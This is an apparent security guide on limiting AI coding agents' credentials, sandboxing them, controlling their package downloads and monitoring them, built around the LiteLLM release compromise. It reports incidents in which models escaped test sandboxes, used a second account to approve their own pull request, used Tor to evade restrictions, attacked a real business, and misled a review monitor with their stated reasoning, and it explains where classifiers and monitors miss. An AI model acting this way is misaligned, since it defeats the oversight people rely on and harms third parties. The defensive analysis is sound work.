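
### The key that LiteLLM did not revoke

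LiteLLM, the Python library for calling many AI models, was compromised in March 2026 and again in October. Its developers ran an experimental service, the LiteLLM Agent Platform, whose agents wrote code and opened pull requests on GitHub. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account of how that service led to the second compromise.

On 27 May someone committed a configuration file containing the platform's master key to a public repository. The company soon noticed, overwrote the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the commit.

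The platform held the GitHub token that its agents used to open pull requests. That job requires access to a few repositories and no control over their settings, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's rights. GitHub also treated the token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so the thief did not face the extra check that GitHub normally makes before sensitive changes.

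The attacker pushed commits to temporary branches of internal repositories. The commits triggered workflows that collected secrets from the build pipeline, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker deleted the records of these runs minutes later.

On 21 October the attacker tried to make the release repository fetch its code from a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". Strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker switched them off with the owner's token. Releases normally also needed approval from an account that worked only on one physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker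 started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The malicious version reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

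Wang points out that the owner's token could have removed the two-engineer rule anyway. Relaxing the office-device rule therefore probably made the attack harder to notice rather than making it possible. The rights on the agents' token mattered more. If that token could only have opened pull requests in one repository, someone with the master key could have proposed malicious code but not switched off the release rules.

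### Working through the agent's credentials

Before giving an agent a task, the company should list every credential the agent's process can reach, including those inherited from the user's account, such as environment variables, SSH keys, cloud logins and the computer's password store. On a cloud server, the agent may also inherit the server's own identity. The list should include secrets the agent can reach indirectly through the build pipeline, which is how LiteLLM's attacker got the engineers' tokens. A simple check is to open a shell under the agent's account and see which services work without a login.

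The company can then remove whatever the task does not need. For the dependency fix, most of an engineer's credentials can go:

| Credential on the engineer's machine | Does the fix need it? | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub login for all company repositories | Only in part | Permission to write a branch and open a pull request in one repository |
| npm publishing token | No | Nothing, or a read-only token if the project uses private packages |
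| Cloud login | No | Nothing |
| Database password | Only if the tests use a database | A temporary database with invented data |
| Key for the AI model | Yes, but only the harness uses it | Nothing that the project's tests can read |

In Goel's experiment, clearing secrets from the environment added only 22.7 seconds and did not prevent any task from being finished. The GitHub permission still needs some care, because a new branch can start a workflow that has its own secrets. Editing workflow files requires a separate GitHub permission, which a dependency fix does not need.

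The agent's remaining keys should be short-lived, with a new one for each task. A small service can issue a key when the task starts and let it expire soon after. This takes some engineering, and long jobs need repeated renewals and stop if the service fails. The agents in Anthropic's tests ran for 10 hours or more, and a 10-hour job would need 40 keys if each lasted 15 minutes.

For some tasks, the agent does not need to hold a key. A separate program, usually called a proxy, can hold it instead. The agent sends its request with a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key before forwarding the request. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a proxy that checks the destination, request type and path before inserting the key. This prevents a key for opening pull requests from being used to delete a repository, even though both requests go to GitHub.

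A hijacked agent can still misuse the requests that the proxy allows, for instance by opening a malicious pull request. The proxy is also an attractive target. LiteLLM's server, for example, keeps a company's keys for many AI providers in a single database, so one compromised server exposes them all, as *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) explains.

The agent should have its own identity, separate from any employee's, so that logs show which actions it took and the company can disable it without locking out a person. LiteLLM could not tell at first which accounts were safe, and Wang says it removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation. If many employees share the agent, it also needs a way to avoid giving any of them code that they could not open themselves. Goel suggests tokens that delegate to the agent no more than the user's own authority. These tokens require more infrastructure,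 and narrowly scoped ones can hinder legitimate work.

A person should approve anything that publishes a release, deletes data or changes permissions. Releases and deletions are hard to undo, and an agent that can change permissions could remove its other limits. The approval has to depend on something the agent and its credentials cannot reach. At LiteLLM, one thief controlled both approving accounts, and in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 used a second account to vouch for its own pull request. A physical security key held by the approver is harder to imitate than a second account.

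### Forty keys or one

Malware in a package could run during the agent's tests and copy every credential it can find. On an ordinary developer's machine, it might get 40 keys, each for a different system and valid for 90 days from issue. Keys of mixed ages would have 45 days left on average. In a restricted setup, the malware would get one key that opens one repository and expires 15 minutes after issue. These numbers are illustrative.

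| What happens after the theft | 40 keys, 90 days | One key, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The thief first tries the keys four and a half hours later | About 40 systems open | Nothing opens |
| The thief uses them at once, and the company revokes them after a day | 40 systems open for a day | One repository opens for at most 15 minutes |
| Nobody notices | 40 systems open for 45 days on average | One repository opens for at most 15 minutes |
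| The malware stays on the machine, which runs 20 tasks a day | 40 systems open, and renewed keys too | One repository opens for up to 5 hours a day |

The fifteen-minute lifetime stops a thief who acts slowly, but automated malware can copy a repository in that time, and the thief keeps the copy after the key expires. Against such malware, restricting the key to one repository matters more than the expiry time. The last row also applies only if every task concerns the same repository. If the agent moves between repositories, the malware can gain access to each one, which is a good reason to delete the agent's machine after every task.

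Even a 90-day limit on a credential's lifetime is much better than none. Sonar's *your secrets are leaking to ai coding agents* cites a 2025 Verizon report in which the median time to fix a secret leaked in a public repository was 94 days. Under a 90-day limit, LiteLLM's master key would have expired by late August, about six weeks before the attacker used it.

### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing, which both npm and PyPI offer, removes the need to store a publishing token. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, the hosting platform gives it a signed statement of its identity, valid for a few minutes. The registry checks the signature, confirms that the repository and workflow match the maintainer's settings, and returns a temporary credential for uploading that package.

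The registry cannot detect tampering with the workflow. At TanStack, the attackers' code took the temporary credential from the build server's memory. LiteLLM had moved its releases to a separate repository after the March attack and apparently adopted trusted publishing, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*. In a later attack, the attacker did not need to take a credential from memory. The attacker changed where the official pipeline got its code, and the pipeline then signed and published the malicious version.

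With trusted publishing, anyone who can change the release workflow can in effect publish the package. An agent that fixes dependencies should therefore have no write access to the release repository. A human approval step also helps, but it is safer at the registry than on the code host. LiteLLM's approval rules were on GitHub, where the owner's stolen token could switch them off. npm's staged publishing requires a maintainer to pass a two-factor check at npm before the release goes out, so a stolen GitHub token would not be enough to publish.

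### Approvals that saved the password

A company can also leak credentials through its agent's permission settings. When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". The program then saves a rule in the project folder, in `.claude/settings.local.json`. The rule is sometimes a general pattern and sometimes the exact command, including any password or key in it. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) describes what the security company Apiiro found when it searched public GitHub repositories for these files in early November.

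Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file, of which 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret. These copies held 1,379 different secrets, and older versions in the repositories' histories held another 734. Including shared settings files and saved agent conversations, the total was 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. The secrets included 379 database passwords and 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and npm, and one secret was the owner password for a medical-records database.

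Apiiro did not test any of the credentials, so the share that still work is unknown, though one company it notified confirmed that its key did. Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it either matched a known key format or appeared next to a public server's address, and an AI reviewer also had to agree. Apiiro also sells security products, as IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) points out. But a much smaller search in April had found the same problem. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of roughly 46,500 packages included the settings file, and that 33 of those files held live credentials.

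Claude Code tries to keep the file private by adding it to an exclusion list in the user's own Git settings, so Git on that computer ignores it. Those settings are not copied with the project, so a colleague who copies the folder to another computer may not have the exclusion. The exclusion also has no effect on a file that someone has already committed. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days.

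Secret scanners missed many of the leaks. IT Post says that of the 1,122 files, the widely used scanner gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and 215 were flagged by neither. Scanners are good at recognising the fixed formats of commercial keys, but a database password in the middle of a command looks like any other word.

Boris Cherny replied for the Claude Code team on Hacker News on 7 November. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) quotes him as saying that the team is "looking into what we can do to prevent this", possibly by building in a secret scanner. He recommended auto mode instead of hand-written permission lists. When another commenter replied that auto mode can also save sensitive commands, he called it a "good catch". He gave no date for a fix. Users had reported the problem since August 2025, but Anthropic's bug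 tracker automatically closed their reports after 60 days without activity.

Cherny also said the public copies came from developers who had created the files and checked them in by hand, but that is probably only part of the explanation. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit with Claude as co-author had changed the file. This suggests that Claude often committed the file without anyone noticing the secrets, though it does not show who chose to include it, since a developer may have told Claude to commit everything.

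A company that finds such a file should first replace every credential the file has ever contained. Deleting the file leaves the secrets in the repository's history and in other people's copies, of which Apiiro found 211. The company can then stop tracking the file and exclude it in the project's own settings, which apply to everyone. Keeping secrets out of commands prevents the leak altogether, because Claude Code would have saved only a placeholder if the agent had used one.

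### How many requests a person can read

The "don't ask again" button exists because answering the same request repeatedly is tiresome. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading such requests and approve them by habit. A security practitioner writes on ironPeak that when a coding agent requests approval, "you glance at it for half a second and hit allow". The practitioner later found database passwords and other keys in a settings file they had committed.

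There seems to be no published measurement of how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them. Apiiro's figures do not measure this, since a developer could read a command carefully and still not know that Claude Code would save it. A company could collect its own data by occasionally inserting a harmless request that an attentive engineer should refuse.

The number of requests is easier to measure. Zhao examined 28,087 tool calls from 52 real coding sessions, or about 540 per session. Asking for approval before every action that changes something would have interrupted 53% of the calls, or about 288 per session. Answering those requests would take 24 minutes at the five seconds each that Zhao assumes, or less than two and a half minutes at half a second each.

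Every way of reducing the requests has a drawback. Saved rules for familiar commands lower the rate in Zhao's data to 29%, or about 154 requests per session, but nobody checks later uses of an approved command. Auto mode exposes the company to the classifier's errors. Turning off the prompts saves the most time but leaves the agent with all of the user's access.

The most sensible approach is probably to remove the agent's credentials first and then have it request approval for very few actions. If an agent has no publishing token and no access to live systems, most of its commands are not worth a person's attention. Approval requests can then be limited to publishing, deletion and permissions, which an engineer has reason to read. However, Goel notes that approval does not prevent errors in an approved operation.

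### Permissions enforced in code

Several research designs enforce the agent's limits with ordinary software that the model cannot change. Zhao's Aegis OS, a preprint from October 2026, gives each agent its own copy of the project, where it can edit files and run tests without approval. When the agent finishes, the system compares the copy with the original and submits the combined changes to a person for approval. A proxy outside the copy holds the secrets, so code that runs in the copy has none to steal.

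The measured overhead is small. Making the copy took 6 milliseconds for 1,000 files on a Mac and between 16 and 35 milliseconds on Linux, depending on the file system. Requests for approval fell to about 1% of tool calls in the real sessions, or six per session. Zhao also ran 80 attacks of eight kinds, all of which succeeded without the system and none of which succeeded with it.

Because these limits are fixed rules, repeating the same attacks should not change the result. The remaining risks are bugs and kinds of attack that Zhao did not try. When Zhao switched off the components one at a time, the kind of attack each one guarded against became possible again. The components therefore don't back each other up, and a flaw in one would expose whatever it protects.

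Goel also timed simpler controls of the same sort. Checking pipeline scripts against a fixed policy made the agent 207.9 seconds faster, because it explored less. A shorter list of permitted tools added 36.4 seconds, and the agent completed 6 of 10 tasks instead of 7. With only ten runs, that difference could be chance, but one would also expect failures when a task needs a tool that is not on the list.

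These designs are harder to apply in real projects. Aegis OS protects only what passes through it, so the company must disable or intercept the agent's built-in tools for running commands and writing files. The copying step skips the folder of installed packages in JavaScript projects, so the agent presumably has to reinstall them before running the tests, which would take far longer than 6 milliseconds. Jha and colleagues still list enforceable limits on agent authority as an open research problem.

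Agents have good reason to change some of the files that need the most protection. Aegis OS places special guards on build scripts, workflow files and `package.json`, which lists a JavaScript project's dependencies, because an attacker could use any of them to run code later. But fixing a dependency often requires editing `package.json`, and an engineer who gets the same warning with every routine update may soon approve the changes without reading them.

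## Isolating the agent and controlling what it downloads

Taking credentials away from an agent limits what an attacker can steal, but a malicious package can still copy the source code, change a file that an engineer will run later, or attack other machines on the company's network. To prevent that, the company has to confine the code the agent runs and control what the agent downloads.

### Four kinds of boundary

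The lightest boundary is a set of rules that the operating system enforces on one program and everything that program starts. macOS includes a framework for this called Seatbelt, and coding agents on Linux commonly use a tool called bubblewrap. The rules limit which files the program can open and where it can connect. They apply while the program runs, so they hold even if a command does more than its name suggests. But the program still shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw there could let it bypass the rules.

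A program in a container has its own set of files and can access only the host folders that someone has shared with it, so it can't read an engineer's SSH keys unless someone puts them inside. A container uses the host computer's kernel, while a virtual machine has its own. Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation for Claude Code. Neither a container nor a virtual machine protects what the company places inside it. An agent can damage any project folder it can write to and, with an open network, leak anything it can read. Sandbox software can also have flaws, as OpenAI found when its models escaped a sealed test environment in July.

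A company can also keep sensitive files under a separate account or on a separate machine that the agent reaches only through a narrow channel. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a case that calls for this. Roy's agent works on a physics simulation that includes confidential files. The agent starts the compiler, which must read those files to build the program, but the agent must not read them itself. The container, the harness's permission rules and its sandbox can't enforce this because they can't distinguish the compiler's reads from the agent's.

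Roy listed fifteen ways the contents of the files could reach the agent. The sandbox covered nine, and the permission rules covered three, two of which the sandbox also covered, so five were left uncovered by either. The container covered none because the files were in the folder it shared. Roy worked most of this out from documentation, apparently Claude Code's, and tried only two of the fifteen, so the counts don't measure how often an agent would use the gaps. The gaps remained even though Roy's list of forbidden actions grew from 14 rules to 586 over five weeks.

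A trusted program running under a second account could hold the files, build the simulation on request and return a filtered result. The filter has to hide compiler messages that quote the files, but the agent needs those messages to correct its mistakes, so this approach works better for stable files than for code the agent is helping to write.

### What Claude Code's sandbox leaves out

Claude Code's built-in sandbox relies on operating-system rules and is off by default. Even when it is turned on, according to Anthropic, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a component is missing or the platform is unsupported, as with ordinary Windows. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can retry it outside, and in auto mode a classifier decides whether to allow that. To prevent both, an administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start without a sandbox and disable the retry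 for the whole company. Some tools, including Docker, don't work inside the sandbox, so developers exempt them, and exempt commands run with the user's full access.

The sandbox automatically blocks commands inside it from changing Claude Code's project settings, the VS Code settings folder or the scripts that Git runs on its own. This would stop a package from planting startup commands in the local project, although Mini Shai-Hulud used stolen tokens to plant its commands through GitHub.

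Credentials stay readable unless the company lists them for protection. Claude Code can also give commands a placeholder in place of the real key, but that feature depends on an experimental setting, and on macOS it blocks credential files instead of substituting placeholders.

The agent's web tool also runs outside the sandbox, so a list of approved domains limits what an installed package can contact, but not what the agent can fetch with that tool. Anthropic says the built-in sandbox is not sufficient for fully unattended runs. For those, the company deploying the agent should run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime (a separate program still in beta). Claude Code's cloud sessions run in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, and the user's GitHub token is held outside it.

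### How OpenAI's Codex compares

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has stricter defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a local sandbox that is on by default, has no network access and normally allows writing only in the project and temporary folders. Codex's web search uses an OpenAI-maintained index rather than live pages, which gives attackers fewer chances to plant instructions. As with Claude Code, users have to configure Codex to hide local secrets, which they can do by denying access to particular files or patterns.

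Codex's cloud version splits each job in two. A setup phase with network access installs packages, and then the agent works offline by default. Codex makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. This protects secrets well from the agent but less well from the packages, because setup downloads third-party code while the network and the secrets are available. A company should leave out any secret that setup does not need.

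### How sandboxes have performed in tests

Zhao's Aegis OS sandbox stopped all 80 test attacks on both macOS and Linux. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, compared several defences, using 120 harmless coding actions to measure false alarms:

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed text patterns | 43.9% | 0% |
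| A small language model as judge | 100% | 98.3% |
| Fixed rules enforced outside the model | 93.9% | 0% |

The model's perfect record is worthless in practice because the model refused nearly everything. It was also a small model running locally, so its results are weak evidence about the classifier in auto mode. The fixed rules blocked every attack only after an audit of the first results, so 93.9% is the better estimate. Each research team also tested its own design against attacks it had chosen, and a determined attacker would look for others.

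Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke through its sandbox software to reach something off limits. It did find that models had used various configuration mistakes, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. A configuration mistake also caused the July incidents, so for most companies, checking the settings is probably more urgent than buying a stronger sandbox.

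### Blocking outbound connections by default

Limiting outbound network access makes it harder for malware to send stolen data off the machine or download the additional code it often needs from the attacker. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that file limits and network limits depend on each other. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access can send out any key it can read, and one with unrestricted file access can tamper with the system to get a network connection.

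The usual approach is to block all connections except those to named destinations. To build the list, a company can run a typical job with everything blocked, see which connections fail, and approve the ones it can explain. *Running Codex safely* describes a similar policy that OpenAI uses for its own staff. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

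The dependency fix needs only three destinations: the model provider for the harness, a package registry for the install, and GitHub for the pull request. It doesn't need them all at once, so the company could split the job. It would first download the packages with no secrets present, then run the tests with no network, then have a small program outside the sandbox send the finished branch to GitHub. If install scripts are off, the new package's code never runs while GitHub is reachable. Tests that contact outside services would need local substitutes for those services.

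Many jobs are harder to split, and data can leave or bad code can enter through an approved site. Claude Code's network filter checks a site's name but does not look inside encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish the company's GitHub repository from an attacker's. Anthropic warns that allowing all of github.com can let data out, and that code might disguise a connection to a forbidden site as one to an approved site. The Nx malware posted stolen keys in public GitHub repositories, and a rule allowing GitHub would not have blocked those uploads.

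AISI's agents also misused GitHub, and one used Tor to get past some of its restrictions. A default block should have stopped the Tor connection but not the malicious pull request.

Filtering by request type and path, as Zhao's proxy does, is safer than filtering by site. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, so the company must install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox. For an agent that only installs packages, it is simpler to provide an internal copy of the package registry that accepts no uploads.

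### Controlling which packages come in

The first control is to pin exact versions, including those of indirect dependencies, in a lockfile. Otherwise, code that passed review can change its behaviour without anyone editing it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a SafeDep demonstration in which a harmless script named a dependency but no version. If someone later published a malicious version of that dependency, the script would fetch it on its next run, and reviewers could not have caught it because it did not exist when they checked the script.

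An internal registry proxy is a company server that fetches packages from npm or PyPI for all the company's machines and refuses any that break its rules. An agent can't bypass the proxy by changing its local settings, as long as the sandbox blocks the public registries. In October GitHub launched such a service for npm. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026), it can block downloads based on malware reports, known vulnerabilities, provenance records, install scripts and age.

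Turning off install scripts, as npm 12 does by default, keeps a new package's code from running until the tests load it. npm 12 also refuses packages that come directly from a Git repository or a web address, unless someone allows them. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that a Git dependency could run code during installation even with scripts off.

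Some packages need to run their scripts, for instance to compile part of their code. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that developers can approve these packages individually. The approvals go into `package.json` (Trent, *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, 2026). If a build fails, an agent might well approve the script itself, so a person should review any changes to the approvals.

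### Making new releases wait

A minimum release age setting makes the installer ignore a package version until it has been public for a set time. According to a list Willison quoted, pnpm, Yarn, Bun, Deno and npm for JavaScript and uv and pip for Python had some form of this setting by February 2026.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides the best evidence for waiting before installing new releases. It reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 that used stolen credentials. The attackers published 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. The removal time of the remaining one is unknown. The study covers only discovered attacks, so it can't show how well waiting works against malware that stays hidden for months.

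Santos-Grueiro also tested pnpm's optional provenance rule, which would have blocked the malicious Nx and axios releases. It flagged only 17 of the 41 releases, because most of the packages had no provenance to begin with. It also blocked the latest versions of 1.6% of popular packages, mostly because of one security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. But it flagged all five releases that a one-day wait might have missed, although Santos-Grueiro had to infer that those five lacked provenance. The rule is therefore a useful addition to a short wait, but not a replacement for it.

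Suppose an agent installs packages 30 times a day at even intervals and always takes the newest version allowed. If a malicious release of one package stays online for eight hours, the agent makes ten installs in that time.

| Situation | No waiting rule | Seven-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Every install includes the package | 10 infected installs | None |
| One install in ten includes it, at random | 65% chance of at least one infected install | None |
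| Every install includes it, and the release stays online for ten days | 300 infected installs | 90 infected installs |

In the first row, the agent would install the malware within 48 minutes, probably before anyone had reported it. The last row shows that if nobody finds the malware before the wait ends, waiting only delays its installation.

Malware could still be discovered if everyone waited to install new packages, because detection doesn't depend entirely on victims. Security companies scan packages as they appear, as they did with axios and with the package that Mythos 5 published.

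The setting also has to work as the company expects. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* describes a default wait of one day, but Santos-Grueiro found that pnpm will still install a release less than a day old if no older one fits the request. A project that asks for a just-published fix could get it immediately. Recent versions enforce the wait strictly if it is set explicitly. Nesbitt's *Package Manager Trends* (2026) mentions a compromise at Nx in which an old version of pnpm had ignored the setting. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) describes a project whose misnamed setting delayed nothing. A company can test the setting by trying to install a package published that day.

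A seven-day delay is common. Tanaka and colleagues found it in 64.3% of the Dependabot configurations with a general delay, though only 135 of the 1,462 popular repositories they studied had adopted any delay by the end of April. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company-wide proxy that refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days, about six a day. All those Jurković checked were normal releases, so the rule's everyday drawback is some waiting for harmless updates.

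The larger drawback is that security fixes arrive later. Publishing a fix often shows attackers where the flaw is, and a strict seven-day rule leaves the company exposed for another week. If its staff normally take a month to install fixes, the wait may make no difference. But a company that uses an agent to fix vulnerabilities within an hour would lose most of the benefit of that speed.

Dependabot avoids the problem by letting security updates skip the wait, and Nesbitt reports that other update tools have added similar exemptions. The exemption should cover one exact version, because exempting a whole package also lets in the attacker's next release. In the axios attack, a company that had exempted all of axios to get the maintainers' version 0.30.3 would also have let in the malicious 0.30.4. For an urgent fix, it seems best to have a person compare the new version with the old one and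 approve only the new version. Meanwhile, the agent can test the new version in a sandbox with no secrets or network access.

### Anthropic's practices for testers

On 31 August 2026, a month after disclosing the first three incidents, Anthropic published practices for organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. They apply in full to cyber evaluations in which the tester supplies the harness, sandbox or agent, and Anthropic follows them too. They do not apply to customers using public models with safeguards. But several would suit any company that lets an agent do security work:

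| Practice for testers | How it applies to a company's security work |
|---|---|
| No internet by default, only a connection to the model | Suits code review and most test runs; other jobs need named exceptions |
| Keep the model's API keys outside the sandbox | Applies unchanged, and to other keys where possible |
| Verify the isolation before every evaluation | A script can confirm before each job that a forbidden connection and a forbidden file are out of reach |
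| Have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet | Probably worth the effort only for penetration testing or models with loosened safeguards |
| Confirm that the task is solvable | Often impossible, so the agent needs a permitted way to stop |
| State the targets, permitted actions and network limits as instructions, not as descriptions of the environment | Applies unchanged |

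The practices also call for live monitoring that can end a run. In August, Anthropic said it was preparing companion practices for partners using Mythos 5. Those would better fit a company that runs penetration tests with a Mythos model. Such a company should probably follow the testers' version in full, including the escape test, until it has the companion practices.

Anthropic applied some of the same ideas to its own systems, mostly before the incidents. In early April it began a company-wide security effort and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and cut the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to customer data or model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Its internal services must now verify each other's identity before communicating.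 After the incidents, it also isolated its high-risk cyber tests more strongly. The earlier effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the July incidents happened. A company could make a similar mistake by carefully protecting its live systems but leaving a test server open.

AISI has also changed its default, and staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. It is adding detailed network controls to its practice networks, which its other tests already had, and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. AISI had accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models became more capable. A company that widens an agent's network access for one job should set a date to review that access, and also review it whenever the company switches to a new model.

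## Monitoring the agent and stopping it

A sandbox that allows a connection to GitHub can't distinguish a useful pull request from a malicious one, so a person or a program has to examine the agent's actions, before they run or afterwards in the record.

Checking an agent's action before it happens can prevent harm, but the check has to be quick, and each false alarm interrupts the work. A reviewer can later look at the whole run and connect steps that seemed harmless individually. This review can't undo a deletion or a theft, but it can lead the company to cancel a stolen key sooner, warn other victims and remove permissions the agent should not have had.

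There may be little time to stop an agent. Opus 4.7 attacked a real business during a test, and the timeline in Anthropic's assessment shows about 45 actions between finding the website and finishing the download of every user's email address. If the run's roughly 2,070 actions were spread evenly over 10 to 34 hours, the theft took about 13 to 45 minutes, so a reviewer who read the record the next morning would have been too late to stop it.

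### Three live checks

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how Opus 5's cyber classifiers check for hacking. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the input and output. The check covers everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a malware sample in a folder could cause a block even if the engineer's request was innocent.

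Auto mode looks for actions the user didn't authorise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run unchecked. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a fast classifier, and a slower one re-examines whatever the first one flags. The classifiers receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the files or web pages the agent has read, which keeps planted instructions away from them. After a denial, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or shuts down if it is running without a user.

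By default, auto mode lets the agent install packages that the project already lists, so it would normally allow the compromised update in the dependency example. It also doesn't track what the package's code does once it is running.

The third check is the blocking monitor that Anthropic built for its own test environments in August 2026. It looks for an agent that aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, whereas auto mode normally lets the agent continue.

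A company could copy part of this with a fixed rule, such as ending a job the first time it tries to reach an unlisted address. The rule would sometimes end a job because a harmless program had checked for updates, so the company would need to test it on ordinary jobs first. Anthropic's practices for testers allow the monitor to be either a rule or a model, but it must have the scope of the exercise, because otherwise it can't distinguish a permitted target from a stranger's server.

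### How the checks did on the summer's incidents

Anthropic ran these checks, and its later review of records, on the first three incidents:

| Check | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers: turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode: actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Blocking monitor | Caught, no rate given | Caught, no rate given | Caught, no rate given |
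| Later review of the record | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The cyber classifiers would have stopped all three runs, because a single flag is enough to end a session. They flagged the instructions, before the model had done anything. That is good protection against someone using a public model to hack, but it would also have stopped the authorised exercise. The result therefore doesn't show that the classifiers can detect when an authorised attack has moved to the wrong target.

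Anthropic calculated auto mode's figures from recordings in which nothing had been denied, so they don't measure how much harm it would have prevented. In a live run, the first denial would have changed what the agent did next. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real business after a denial, so denying 55% of its actions would probably have been enough to stop the attack. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. Anthropic did not test how often it would eventually have got past auto mode, and a single allowed upload could have done most of the damage.

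The limits on repeated denials may matter more than the denial rate. If denials were random, a 66% rate would give any three consecutive actions a 29% chance of all being denied, so the user would hear about it almost at once. At 7%, the chance would be about 1 in 2,900, and the agent would probably reach the limit of 20 denials first, after nearly 300 actions.

Anthropic suspects the rate was so low for the research model because the run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block. Auto mode might treat a company's penetration test just as leniently.

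The blocking monitor's success is encouraging but less surprising, since Anthropic built it after these incidents to catch this kind of behaviour. No public results yet show how it handles a failure its designers had not seen.

The later review used Opus 4.8 to read the records, then applied a second filter to whatever it flagged. The review missed the Mythos 5 incident because a model's stated reasoning can mislead a monitor that relies on it.

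A more basic problem was that Anthropic sampled only 0.2% of records for review in the part of its activity where the incidents happened, according to rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the company's August risk report. At that rate, a random sample would have had about a 1.2% chance of including at least one of the six runs behind the first three incidents. Anthropic now reviews nearly all of its internal agent use. A company with a few hundred agent sessions a month could probably review all of them automatically.

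### Auto mode's misses and false alarms

Auto mode has more published error rates than the other checks, and they vary greatly with the test. Most come from Anthropic's first account of the system and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The last row comes from BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises a stress test.

| Test material | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
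|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of Claude overstepping | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not measured |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not given |
| 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% |

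The 17% is probably the most relevant figure for an agent that oversteps on its own, though it represents only about nine missed actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise overwriting the branch's history. The stress test went so badly for the same reason, since it placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Precise instructions should therefore help auto mode as well as the agent.

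Anthropic also measured how often people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for auto mode. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is strong evidence of approval fatigue. However, they weren't working on their own projects, so an engineer with a live database at risk might be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

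A false-alarm rate of 0.4% would mean about two wrong denials in a session of 540 actions, the average in Zhao's data. An agent can usually recover from these by trying another way. A rate near 20% would make auto mode tiresome for any job with unclear boundaries.

### When defence looks like attack

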